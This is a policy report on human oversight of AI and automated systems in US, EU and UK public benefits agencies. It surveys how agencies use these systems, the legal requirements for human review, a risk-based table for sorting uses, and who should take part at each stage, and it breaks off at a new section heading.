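# Human oversight of AI in public benefits administration: what it requires and who should take part

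## AI in benefits agencies and the guides on overseeing it

Public benefits are payments and services, such as food aid, health coverage, unemployment pay and home care, that governments provide to people who meet set conditions. Two of the largest in the United States are Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps households buy food. Federal law sets the main rules, and state or county agencies take applications and decide cases. Those agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read documents, answer questions, recommend decisions and flag cases that look wrong.

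Human oversight of AI means that people supervise an AI system and have the power to question, change, suspend or end its use. Officials and advocates both want it, but they often mean different things by it. The phrase can refer to a clerk who approves what is on the screen or to a committee that can cancel the contract.

### From application to appeal, and where AI enters

A case starts when an applicant gives the agency details of their income and household. The agency verifies those details by checking documents such as pay slips and matching the applicant against other databases. It then decides whether the applicant is eligible and for how much, and sends a notice with the outcome and the reasons. Anyone who disagrees can appeal to a human hearing officer. An applicant who qualifies becomes a recipient, and the agency repeats much of the process at each renewal. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility,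 Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that, from January 2027, states must renew many adults on Medicaid every six months instead of the usual twelve.

An adverse decision is one that denies, cuts, ends or reclaims a benefit, or accuses someone of fraud. It can occur at several of these points, and an AI system that handles only paperwork can still cause one.

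People often encounter a chatbot first, before the agency has decided anything about their case. Someone asks the agency's website whether a part-time job affects Medicaid, and software composes or selects an answer. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) points out that a wrong answer can leave an eligible person without the benefit, or lead an applicant to fill in a form incorrectly and be accused of fraud.

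During verification, document-reading software extracts details such as a Social Security number or an income figure from an uploaded pay slip, so that no one has to retype them. This is appealing because agencies handle so many documents. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a Maryland programme in which staff process more than 150,000 documents a month by hand. The state has contracted with the AI company Anthropic for an assistant that will help residents apply and caseworkers check those documents. (A caseworker is anyone who works directly with applicants or recipients, at an agency or a nonprofit.) If the software misreads one digit of an income figure, everyone who opens the file afterwards sees the wrong income for that household, a risk that is easy to overlook.

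Policy lookup tools help caseworkers find rules, such as how to count a student's earnings. The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) rates a tool as low risk if it directs the caseworker to the right section of the official manual. It rates a tool that answers staff questions directly as higher risk, because staff may pass a wrong answer on to the public.

Some software recommends approving or denying benefits, and a caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation. HHS puts tools that recommend eligibility decisions in the same top tier of risk as tools that make them. The reason is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, an agency should presume that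 it has an automated system and oversee it accordingly.

In care-hours scoring, an assessor records what a disabled or older person can and cannot do, software turns the answers into a score or category, and the result determines how many hours of home care Medicaid will pay for. Because the output is an amount, a harmful result may not look like a denial. De Liban, who sued Arkansas over such an algorithm and won, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that thousands of residents lost hours and that for over a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked.

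An agency can run fraud and error flags on any open case, whatever step it has reached. Software scores cases for risk, and staff review those with the highest scores. The two kinds of flag should be kept separate because a payment error may well be the agency's own, while a fraud flag implies wrongdoing by the recipient. Because fraud by recipients is rare, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note, even a fairly accurate fraud flag can mark mostly honest people. Michigan is the standard example. *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (Daily Press, 2026), which covers criticism of the state's use of AI in food aid, recounts that the state auditor reviewed 22,000 unemployment cases marked as fraud and found no fraud in 93% of them.

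### How many states use it

KFF, a health policy research organisation, and Georgetown University survey state Medicaid officials every year. Forty-nine states and the District of Columbia answered the questions about January 2026 (Florida did not). Brooks and colleagues report that 22 of the 50 use AI in Medicaid. Fifteen use it in eligibility and enrolment and 14 use it to help the public, so at least seven do both.

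States use AI mostly for clerical work. Thirteen have website chatbots. Seven use AI to help eligibility workers find policy, five to read documents, two to transcribe case notes and hearings, and one to improve data matching. Two run bots that collect new contact details or enrol babies who qualify automatically at birth. Brooks and colleagues describe no use in which AI recommends denying coverage. That is mildly reassuring, but these are officials' own answers, and officials may not know everything that a vendor (a company that builds, supplies or runs a system for the agency) has put in its product.

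The food-aid figures look much higher but need more careful reading. APHSA, the agencies' membership association, worked with the Urban Institute, a research organisation, on *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* (July 2026). Of the 39 state SNAP agencies that replied, 32 (82%) were implementing or considering AI or automation to reduce payment errors. That figure would include a state that was only considering a data-entry script.

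A firmer figure from the same survey, though still uncertain, is that 16 states already use tools that flag high-risk cases for extra review. When APHSA and the Urban Institute asked about "predictive analytics" to identify high-risk cases, 21 states said they were using it. The difference may be due to the wording, or to states that have risk scores but do not yet send the cases to anyone. By these counts, between two-fifths and just over half of the responding states sort food-aid cases by predicted risk, which is far more common than any use in the Medicaid survey.

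Agencies will probably use more AI as new federal work requirements give them more to verify. Six states (Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma) told KFF that they were using AI to help implement the Medicaid requirements. Maryland has also won more than $2.6 million in federal grants over two years for AI projects, including one on work verification for food aid and Medicaid, The Center Square reported in *Maryland looks to AI as SNAP rules tighten*. Florida lawmakers included an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in the 2027 budget, according to Axios. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model on how people start an unemployment claim.

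### Does fixed-rule software count as AI?

All these counts depend on what the person answering takes AI to be. Brooks and colleagues found 22 states using AI in Medicaid. They also found 44 states whose systems close a case automatically, on or shortly after the renewal date, if no renewal information has arrived. That takes no machine learning, only a date and a rule. Yet if a recipient's form is sitting unprocessed in a mail room, the software can end the coverage of someone who did everything right. (Thirty-eight states now flag incoming renewal material from every channel to prevent this, up from 33 in 2025.)

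Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would count all 44. They use "AI" for any technology that applies rules to make decisions, including point-scoring assessments and plain data matching. They know that many people object to this usage, but they argue that these systems can fail in the same ways whether or not the software learns. Programmers can mistranslate a regulation into code, input data can be bad, and the agency has removed a person who might have noticed the error. The failure then affects many people at once, and its cause and remedy are hard to find. A recipient whose benefits have stopped also usually cannot tell which sort of software was involved.

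The US Department of Agriculture, which funds SNAP, uses the narrower definition. Its *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) leaves out tools that only execute human-written rules or exactly repeat an observed practice. Examples are a phone menu that responds to button presses, an online form that skips irrelevant questions, and robotic process automation (software that copies routine keystrokes) when it enters data from a trusted source and alerts a caseworker. Those who favor the narrow definition say that such tools have their own uses and problems and deserve separate treatment. This argument has some merit, because a competent person can read a fixed rule and compare it with the regulation, but cannot do that line by line with a model that learned its behaviour from past cases.

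USDA's examples are all low-stakes, however, and the exclusion also covers software that ends benefits by applying fixed rules. USDA partly acknowledged this problem by strongly encouraging agencies to apply the same principles to non-AI automation, especially when it affects people's rights or safety. HHS did the same, and the EDPS covers automated decisions with or without AI. The narrow definition is useful for deciding how to test a system, but the broad one is better for deciding whether a system needs oversight, because a household loses the same money whether or not the software uses AI.

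### Case review, system oversight and earlier involvement

In case review, an agency employee, called the reviewer, checks what the AI produced about one applicant or recipient, before or after it takes effect. An override is a reviewer's departure from the AI's output, and the override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which this happens. The detection rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that reviewers catch.

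A hypothetical example shows how far apart the override rate and the detection rate can be. An agency makes 40,000 food-aid decisions a month, for which its AI recommends 32,000 approvals and 8,000 adverse decisions. Suppose 400 of the adverse recommendations are wrong. Reviewers check all 8,000 and override 400, so the override rate is 5%, the same as the true error rate for adverse recommendations. But if only 100 of the overridden recommendations were actually wrong, the detection rate is 100/400, or 25%. Three hundred households wrongly lose food aid, and reviewers have reversed 300 recommendations that were right.

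The agency can read its override rate from its logs. Measuring the detection rate takes more work, because the agency must independently find out which outputs were wrong. Ignoring the approvals is also risky. If the AI gets the amount wrong in 1% of them, 320 households a month receive too little, or receive too much and may have to pay it back.

In system oversight, people check how the AI performs across all cases and have the power to correct or stop it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of an AI system that regularly underestimates the hours of home care that people with cerebral palsy need. Front-line staff could correct each case for as long as they keep noticing the error, but it makes far more sense for someone with greater authority to correct the system. A reviewer at the invented agency has the same difficulty, because if the 300 missed errors all come from misreading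 one type of pay slip, the reviewer could not tell this from any single file.

The guides emphasize different kinds of oversight. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can still step in before the output takes effect and does harm. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that oversight limited to the moment of decision is poorly suited to public benefits. Each position is right about a different kind of error. A reviewer can stop an unusual one-off error the same day, but catching a repeated error requires someone who can see the pattern. An agency that funds only one kind of oversight will predictably miss errors that the other would catch.

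By the time a reviewer sees a recommendation, someone has already decided what problem the software addresses, what data it uses and what score triggers an action. Yoo and colleagues observe that social workers are rarely present for those decisions, although their clients live with the results. Recipients are rarely present either, nor are advocates, the people who help recipients deal with the agency, such as legal aid lawyers, carers and community organisations. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want recipients and advocates involved from the start, when the agency is still asking how the existing programme works and what is wrong with it, and then through procurement, building and testing, the period before final approval, and live use. Case review cannot substitute for this involvement, because a reviewer can reject a bad recommendation but usually has no say in whether the agency should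 have bought the system.

### The guides

*Rethinking the Loop* is the fullest guide written specifically for benefits agencies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit that works on digital rights, published it jointly with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a project of three advocacy organisations. It first recommends that agencies not use an algorithm that doesn't suit the situation. If they do use one, they should involve everyone it affects and give reviewers the time, information and authority to overturn its output. The two authors drew on a workshop with recipients, advocates, officials and technical experts, and one of them, De Liban, has beaten such a system in court. They are therefore well informed about how these systems fail, but they are not neutral. They acknowledge that research has not yet settled which oversight techniques work in benefits delivery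 or what training reviewers need.

The EDPS, which supervises how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data, approaches oversight from the reviewer's position. Much of its September 2025 report lists assumptions that tend to fail, such as the belief that a person with formal authority to override a system will feel free to use it. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the decisions, and effective only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, which is a stricter test than having a person present. In May 2026 it followed the report with a self-assessment tool based on the same analysis, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist has items that an agency could act on directly, including a maximum workload per shift, a formal right to halt the whole system without reprisal, and a second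 independent reviewer for high-stakes decisions. The EDPS also writes that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the institution should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks.

The Dutch data protection authority published its guidance on algorithmic decision-making in July 2025 after a public consultation. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, the guidance offers examples and questions under five headings: people, technology, design, process and governance. It carries more weight than an advocacy paper or a voluntary checklist because it comes from a regulator and concerns a right people have under European data protection law. The guidance is not specific to benefits, however, and the notice mentions credit and job applications.

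USDA and HHS both published guidance on 29 April 2024. USDA asked the agencies that run its 16 nutrition programmes, which reach one in four Americans, to use AI only where it suits the task and only after reducing the risks. HHS sorted uses of AI into three tiers by their likely effect on rights and safety. Uses in the top tier may be subject to notification and review by HHS. The Coalition for Health AI released two best-practice guides for state Medicaid programmes on 11 May 2026, according to BriefGlance's *AI in Medicaid* (2026).

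| Guide | Date | Written for | Main demand | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking the Loop*, by Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban | September 2025 | US benefits agencies | Involve recipients, advocates and staff from before adoption to retirement | Advocates' recommendations, no legal force |
| USDA framework | April 2024 | State, local, Tribal and territorial nutrition agencies | Use AI only where it fits, after reducing risks | Recommendations; no known withdrawal, but the order behind them is gone |
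| HHS plan | April 2024 | State, local, Tribal and territorial agencies with HHS-funded benefits | Manage AI in proportion to its risk | Never mandatory; present status unclear |
| Dutch authority's guidance, per Digital Government | July 2025 | Organisations that use algorithms in decisions about people | Human intervention with practical effect | Regulator's guidance |
| EDPS report | September 2025 | Providers and users of automated decision systems | Drop false assumptions; equip people to intervene in real time | Analysis, expressly not legal interpretation |
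| EDPS checklist | May 2026 | EU institutions | Document, staff, measure and audit oversight | Voluntary self-assessment, not a compliance test |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required USDA and HHS to write the two federal documents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a revocation does not automatically withdraw documents written under an order. USDA appears to have issued no withdrawal notice, and it is unclear whether HHS still endorses its plan.

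The end of the order has a limited effect. HHS described its recommendations as "not mandatory" from the start. USDA also offered recommendations, and left the binding details to later rules for each programme. Neither document replaced existing law on matters such as appeals, which remains in force. The risk tiers are still a sensible way for a state to sort its systems, but the state should not assume it will have federal backing for using them.

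For SNAP, the more current statement of federal policy is the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's memo *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025). The Service first issued it in January 2024, according to Digital Government Hub's page on the memo, and sent state agencies a revised version on 24 February 2025, about a month after the revocation. The revised memo encourages them to use both AI and robotic process automation within existing statutes and regulations. The Service became the Food and Nutrition Administration on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, so newer federal guidance on food aid will carry that name.

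## Deciding whether to use AI and how much oversight each use needs

An agency has the most freedom before it signs a contract. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban consider rejecting an unsuitable algorithm the most effective way to limit harm, ahead of any kind of oversight. The agency therefore needs to decide first whether AI suits the task and whether it can keep enough people overseeing the system for as long as it runs.

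### Does AI suit the task?

Software handles a task badly when the rule depends on judgement. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give two examples from benefits: whether a person "needs" a service, and whether someone "intends" to deceive the government. An algorithm uses a limited set of facts and cannot adapt to situations outside its model, so it scores unusual cases as if they were ordinary. Disabled people are particularly at risk because the data behind these systems often represent them poorly. A home-care assessment might record that a woman can dress herself but not that it takes her two hours on a bad day.

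Reading a typed pay slip is a better candidate for AI because there is a right answer that anyone can check against the page. Much also depends on what the agency does with the output. Some agencies use AI to find people who probably qualify for a programme they have not applied for. If the prediction is wrong, someone gets a letter they did not need. An agency that used much the same prediction to end benefits could leave a family without food.

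The agency should also write down why it wants the tool. Common reasons are saving staff time, answering the public faster, catching fraud and spending less on benefits. If the goal is to spend less on benefits, a system that saves money by making them harder to get is working as intended, and reviewers cannot fix that by correcting individual cases.

A written goal also makes it easier to compare AI with ordinary alternatives. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that an agency would probably do more good by spending money on staff than on an ineffective chatbot. They cite press coverage of a New York City chatbot that was still getting facts wrong six months after launch, despite $600,000 in spending.

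### Can the agency staff the oversight for as long as the system runs?

In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies that lack the human capacity for long-term oversight to be "extremely cautious" about adopting AI. Besides reviewers, they say, an agency needs people to supervise the system as a whole, consult recipients, adjust the software and, if necessary, shut it down.

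An agency needs the capacity to oversee an AI system for as long as it uses the system, not just at launch. Reviewers leave, budgets shrink and caseloads rise, while the software keeps producing recommendations just as fast. Each remaining reviewer then has less time per case, and reviewers can end up just clicking "approve" even though nobody decided to weaken oversight. Planning for a shutdown is probably the easiest part to forget. If nobody can still process cases by hand, an agency that discovers a serious fault must either keep running the faulty system or stop deciding cases.

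They also propose that an agency consider presuming applicants qualify when it cannot oversee the system in time and decisions are running late. The agency, not the applicant, would then bear the consequences of understaffing. State officials would probably resist this in food aid, where the federal government penalizes states with high payment error rates, and they would need legal authority for it. Still, an agency that could not afford to presume eligibility in these cases has good reason to doubt that it can run the AI safely.

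One difficulty with this advice is that the agencies most tempted to use AI often have the fewest staff and the worst backlogs. They can still begin with uses that need little case review, provided they have judged honestly how much review each use needs.

### The legal minimum in the United States

No US law requires a person to review every benefits decision. Constitutional due process gives people notice and a chance to contest a decision before a human hearing officer. The other rules each cover particular agencies or uses.

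The White House budget office's April 2025 memo, M-25-21, sets the broadest requirements, but it binds only federal agencies. It covers the Social Security Administration's decisions on disability claims but not a state's decisions on SNAP cases, even though federal money pays for SNAP benefits. The requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The memo presumes that decisions about benefits qualify, but software that only digitizes a form usually would not. An agency that uses high-impact AI must test the system before use, train its operators, make sure a human can intervene, and offer affected people human review and appeal where appropriate.

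In state food-aid programs, federal law allows only public employees hired by the state under merit rules to certify that a household qualifies. A February 2025 memo from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service sets out what software may still do and divides tools into two groups.

For the first group, the state only has to notify the Service. The group includes chatbots that answer general questions in Kentucky and Ohio, and scanning software in Kentucky, where a merit employee then assigns each document to a case. In Georgia, a bot prepares some renewals and flags mismatches, and a merit employee makes the decision. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, software processes a household's periodic report without a person if it shows no change, and only incomplete or changed reports go to staff.

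Any other AI or advanced automation needs the Service's approval before use. The memo mentions machine learning and tools that flag case records for extra review. The state must explain how the tool will affect access to the programme, the duties of merit staff, security and privacy, and how the design reduces bias. It must also describe how it will audit an individual action if someone appeals, and how it will keep checking accuracy. A tool that would depart from the regulations also needs a waiver.

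A Texas bot in the notification group shows the limits of sorting by type of technology. It compares the state's case files with state death records and Social Security data. If it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case so that a notice of adverse action goes out. The logic is simple and usually right. But a living person whom another agency has wrongly recorded as dead could lose food aid, and the memo describes no human check before the notice. The requirement for merit staff evidently does not guarantee that an employee looks at every adverse decision.

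In Medicaid, public responsibility for a decision does not guarantee human review. Federal rules allow a state to delegate eligibility decisions only to government agencies with merit-based staff, which keeps those decisions away from private contractors. But the rules do not require an employee to study each case, and they require states to renew coverage automatically when existing data show that a person still qualifies. Automatic renewal helps recipients because they have one less form to return.

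USDA's 2024 framework recommends more than these rules require. The order behind it called for guidance that would maximize access for eligible people, respect the merit-staff rules and identify when a state must notify the department. The guidance was also meant to let people reach a human for appeals and ordinary help, and to let agencies audit the logic of individual decisions. Like the HHS plan, the framework gives examples of higher-risk and lower-risk uses, as APHSA's *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024) explains.

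State laws vary. New York's law on automated decisions in state government, signed in December 2024, originally barred agencies from using automated systems in public assistance without continuing, meaningful human review. Lawmakers amended it within months, and the amending act mainly covers disclosing hiring tools and keeping an inventory of AI. A New York agency should therefore check how much of the original human review requirement remains before relying on it.

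Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point to two other states, Colorado and Connecticut. Colorado requires meaningful human review when an agency uses facial recognition in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which could include an identity check that blocks a claim. Connecticut gives consumers a right to opt out of certain solely automated decisions, but its privacy act exempts state agencies. California's new rules on automated decision-making, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, apply to businesses, so like Connecticut's act they may not help someone who has lost Medicaid.

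### The legal minimum in the European Union

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that refusing a social benefit is a clear example of a legal effect. An agency cannot avoid this restriction by adding a reviewer who approves every score, because the EU's data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review".

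The article has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorizes. The third exception matters most to a benefits agency, and it requires the authorizing law to contain suitable safeguards. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health data, as disability benefit decisions often do.

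The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder to avoid the article by describing an output as advice. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores, which lenders use to decide whether to grant loans. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's risk score could count as the decision if a benefits office almost always follows it. The judgment concerned credit, so later cases will determine how far it applies to benefits, but it gives agencies a reason to look at what staff do with a score.

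The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (Annex III, point 5(a)). Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

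Under the Act, a system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk group, unless it profiles people. A tool that scans documents might qualify for this exemption, but a score that predicts which recipients are likely to commit fraud would not, because it is a form of profiling.

These AI Act duties do not apply yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending both the GDPR and the AI Act (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The AI Act amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The GDPR amendments are still under negotiation, and the Council of the EU announced the member states' position only on 21 October (*Digital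 rulebook*, 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still applies in its existing form, so an agency that waits until late 2027 to consider human involvement may already be breaking it.

### The United Kingdom's newer rules

The UK has moved from restricting automated decisions to allowing most of them with safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They apply to significant decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

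A benefits agency may now automate such a decision, but it must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Human intervention can therefore come after the decision, which protects someone who misses a month's rent in the meantime much less than a check beforehand would.

To automate a decision that uses health data or other specially protected information, an agency needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal basis. Automating a decision about earnings may therefore be more straightforward than automating one about disability. When an authority handles data for a criminal investigation, as in fraud work, it may withhold the usual safeguards if they would prejudice the inquiry, but a person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon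 as reasonably practicable.

What counts as meaningful human involvement remains unsettled. Article 22D lets a government minister specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or do not qualify. On 31 March 2026, the UK regulator, then the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator as summarizing the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

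The guidance does not appear to be final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and a new body, the Information Commission, replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the Information Commission's Office's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that a statutory code, which would carry more weight, is also being prepared. Until the regulator finishes, agencies have the new statute, draft guidance, and older guidance that explains the law Parliament replaced.

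### Is selecting a file for checking an automated decision?

Agencies often say that their software makes no decisions because it only picks files for a person to check. This claim is disputed, but if it is right, most fraud and error flags fall outside Article 22 and its UK successors.

Agencies can argue that a check is not a penalty, because the person keeps the benefit while an employee examines the file, and that employee makes any adverse decision. Agencies have always selected some cases for closer review, sometimes at random. If every such selection counted as a significant decision, even routine tasks such as sorting mail could trigger the law.

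Being selected for review can harm a household before anyone reaches a conclusion, because the agency may freeze a payment or demand new documents. Suppose software flags 500 households, of which 400 have nothing wrong, and the agency gives each ten days to send new pay slips. If one in twenty of those 400 misses the deadline and the agency closes the case, 20 eligible households lose food aid without any employee having judged them ineligible.

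The Dutch data protection authority addressed this problem when it advised its government on selection tools for tax and allowances. The allowances include help with childcare costs, the subject of a scandal in which the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. The authority's view is broadly that automated selection for a manual check can itself fall under Article 22, depending on how seriously it affects the person, and that the later human check does not automatically exempt it. This fits the SCHUFA reasoning, since in both cases an early score can largely determine what happens later.

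The UK draft may support the same reading. *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, says the regulator proposes an "expansive meaning" for "decision". However, the effect on the person must still be significant. The USDA memo requires prior approval for new tools that flag records for extra review, whether or not flagging amounts to a decision.

An agency should judge whether selecting a person for review is a decision by what happens to that person before an employee exercises any judgement. If payments continue and the employee begins with documents already on file, the agency can fairly argue that selection only organizes its work. If selection itself stops a payment or starts a deadline that can end the benefit, the agency should treat it as a decision.

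### The objection to uniform duties

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and his colleagues think that rules imposing the same set of duties on any AI that might influence a benefits decision can easily do more harm than good. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024), they argue that oversight of AI should vary with what is at stake, as the amount of procedure does under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case.

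Nine uses of AI in unemployment insurance can be ranked by how much they are likely to influence the outcome. Gathering documents into a single file ranks lowest, followed by converting images to text, then summarizing or translating documents. Checking draft decisions for errors, grouping similar cases and answering claimants' questions rank in the middle. Flagging suspected fraud, proposing a decision and deciding a claim without a person rank highest. A rule that covers any "meaningful influence" could apply to almost all nine.

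Their example is a right to opt out of AI. Suppose the software only detects blank forms. If many people opt out, the agency has to run a second process by hand, and everyone may wait longer. Pahlka, in *Harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*, similarly criticizes the red tape that may be applied to handwriting recognition and document search, which agencies have used for years.

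The case for using AI depends heavily on how badly the existing process works. Martin and colleagues report that states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic and under 60% once applications surged. They also report that tens of thousands of veterans have died while waiting for their applications for care to be approved, although this does not show that the delay caused the deaths. In SNAP, nearly half of denials in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice.

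Others have quoted this last figure more loosely. In testimony that appears on the legal blog Notice & Comment, Ho told Congress that SNAP denials are "inaccurate 44% of the time". But the measure includes faulty notices as well as wrong outcomes, and a household can get a bad notice about a correct denial. Pahlka's lower figure of one in six is for errors in SNAP eligibility determinations, which are a different set of decisions. These decisions were also not purely human, since caseworkers already relied on computer systems to store data and calculate benefits.

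Even with those corrections, the existing process makes far too many mistakes, so it would be unfair to compare AI with a caseworker who never errs or falls behind. But the figures are not evidence that AI would do better, and a coding error affects far more people than one worker's misunderstanding.

That reach is the main argument for covering simple software too. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point to repeated failures of fixed-rule automation in Medicaid, SNAP and unemployment insurance, and to about $75 million in state liability from litigation over Michigan's fraud-detection system. A rule that exempted simple technology would have missed Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which averaged people's annual income across fortnights, assumed they had earned that amount in each one, and raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people.

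Gilman, a law professor who studies welfare fraud algorithms, adds that due process, privacy and discrimination law developed to restrain people. She thinks these laws are inadequate on their own for harm at this scale, and she wants agencies to stop presuming fraud. Her argument supports overseeing a wide range of AI uses, but it offers little guidance on how much procedure a document scanner needs.

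Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban agree with Martin and colleagues that resources should match the type and risk of each use, and both sides want monitoring. Martin and colleagues propose that agencies regularly check a random sample of AI outputs, which they call a "human alongside the loop". The two sides differ most over public involvement. Martin and colleagues think consultation makes sense for automatic decisions but not for document search, whereas Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want people to have a say in whether the agency adopts a system.

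The agency should include every system in the sorting but vary the oversight each one gets. Each tool, however routine, should have an entry on the agency's list, an employee responsible for it, and a check on a sample of its outputs. These steps take little work. Outside testing, formal consultation, and human review of outputs before they take effect take much more, and the agency should reserve them for uses that need them.

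### Sorting five uses

An agency can classify each use of AI by asking what would happen to a household if a wrong output went unnoticed. It can then ask how quickly and fully it could repair the damage, including harm that back pay would not cover. Finally, it can ask who could notice the error and what they would need to see to do so.

These answers call for different safeguards. Grave consequences are enough on their own to require a person's decision before anything happens. If an error is hard to reverse, a right to complain afterwards is inadequate. If it is hard to spot, adding reviewers may not help, because they will all see the same plausible but wrong information. The agency then needs to check outputs against original documents or other independent evidence.

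| Use | Consequence of an error | Reversibility | Difficulty of spotting it | Starting level of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document scanning | Wrong income or identity enters the file; can lead to denial or debt | Good before a decision, worse afterwards | High: a misread number can look normal | Compare samples with originals; a person checks any scanned fact behind an adverse decision |
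| Policy chatbot for the public | An eligible person gives up or reports something wrongly | Often poor: the agency may never learn who gave up | Very high: there may be no case to review | Test answers regularly, read samples of conversations, offer easy access to staff |
| Approval recommendation | The household gets too much and may owe it back, or too little | Usually fair, though repayment hurts | High: few people question an approval | Check samples, including amounts; send unclear cases to staff |
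| Denial recommendation | Loss of food, income or health care | Money can come later; missed treatment may not | Mixed: the applicant knows about the loss but perhaps not its cause | A person decides every case before it takes effect |
| Fraud flag | Accusation, lost benefits, debt and penalties | Poor: damage can last for years | Very high: intent is rarely visible in data | A person investigates independently before any action; senior staff watch the whole system |

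The fraud flag needs the most oversight because it involves a judgement about intent and its consequences are severe. Some people in Michigan reported fines as high as $100,000, according to Martin and colleagues. The investigator must be free to close the case for lack of evidence without proving that the score was wrong. A flag for a possible payment error can have less oversight, as long as the agency doesn't treat it as an accusation or suspend the benefit.

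Agencies make better use of scarce reviewers when they separate recommendations to deny from recommendations to approve, although HHS ranks the two together, because a wrong denial can leave someone without food or medicine within days. Quick approvals can still harm the people left waiting. In the earlier food-aid example, an agency might let the 32,000 recommended approvals through quickly and send the other 8,000 to staff. If those 8,000 then wait for weeks, or if reviewers take the lack of a quick approval as a hint to refuse, the tool will still produce bad denials even though it officially recommends only approvals.

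Scanning and chatbots are harder to classify. Both rank below fraud flags on the Stanford scale, and the examples in the SNAP memo require only notification. Neither needs a reviewer for every output, which would hardly be possible with a chatbot anyway. But influence on the outcome is an incomplete guide to how much oversight a tool needs, because a single misread digit can decide a case. The oversight a scanner needs depends on where its output goes. If a caseworker sees the extracted income beside the original pay slip, checking a sample may be enough. If the same figure goes straight into a rule that closes cases, the agency should treat the whole chain as an automated denial. The agency should also reclassify its tools whenever it connects one to another.

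## Which people take part at which stage

Once an agency knows how much oversight a use of AI needs, it has to decide who will take part and how much say each person will have. *Rethinking the Loop* divides a system's life into six stages: examining how the programme works now, analysing the problem, procurement, building and testing, the period before final approval, and use with monitoring. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want policy, technical and frontline staff, and the people subject to the system, to contribute at all six. They want the discussion at each stage to include whether AI is suitable at all. They are less specific about who should have the final say.

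Having a say in a decision can mean different things. People who are informed hear about the decision. People who are consulted give their views before it is made, but the decision-maker can ignore them. Someone who decides makes the choice and answers for it. Someone with a veto can block a choice but cannot replace it with another. An agency should write down which of these it is offering, because people invited to a meeting may assume they have more say than they do. Yoo and colleagues cite a review of 24 digital mental health tools in which developers involved end users more often than any other group, but never as decision-makers.

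### Before there is a vendor

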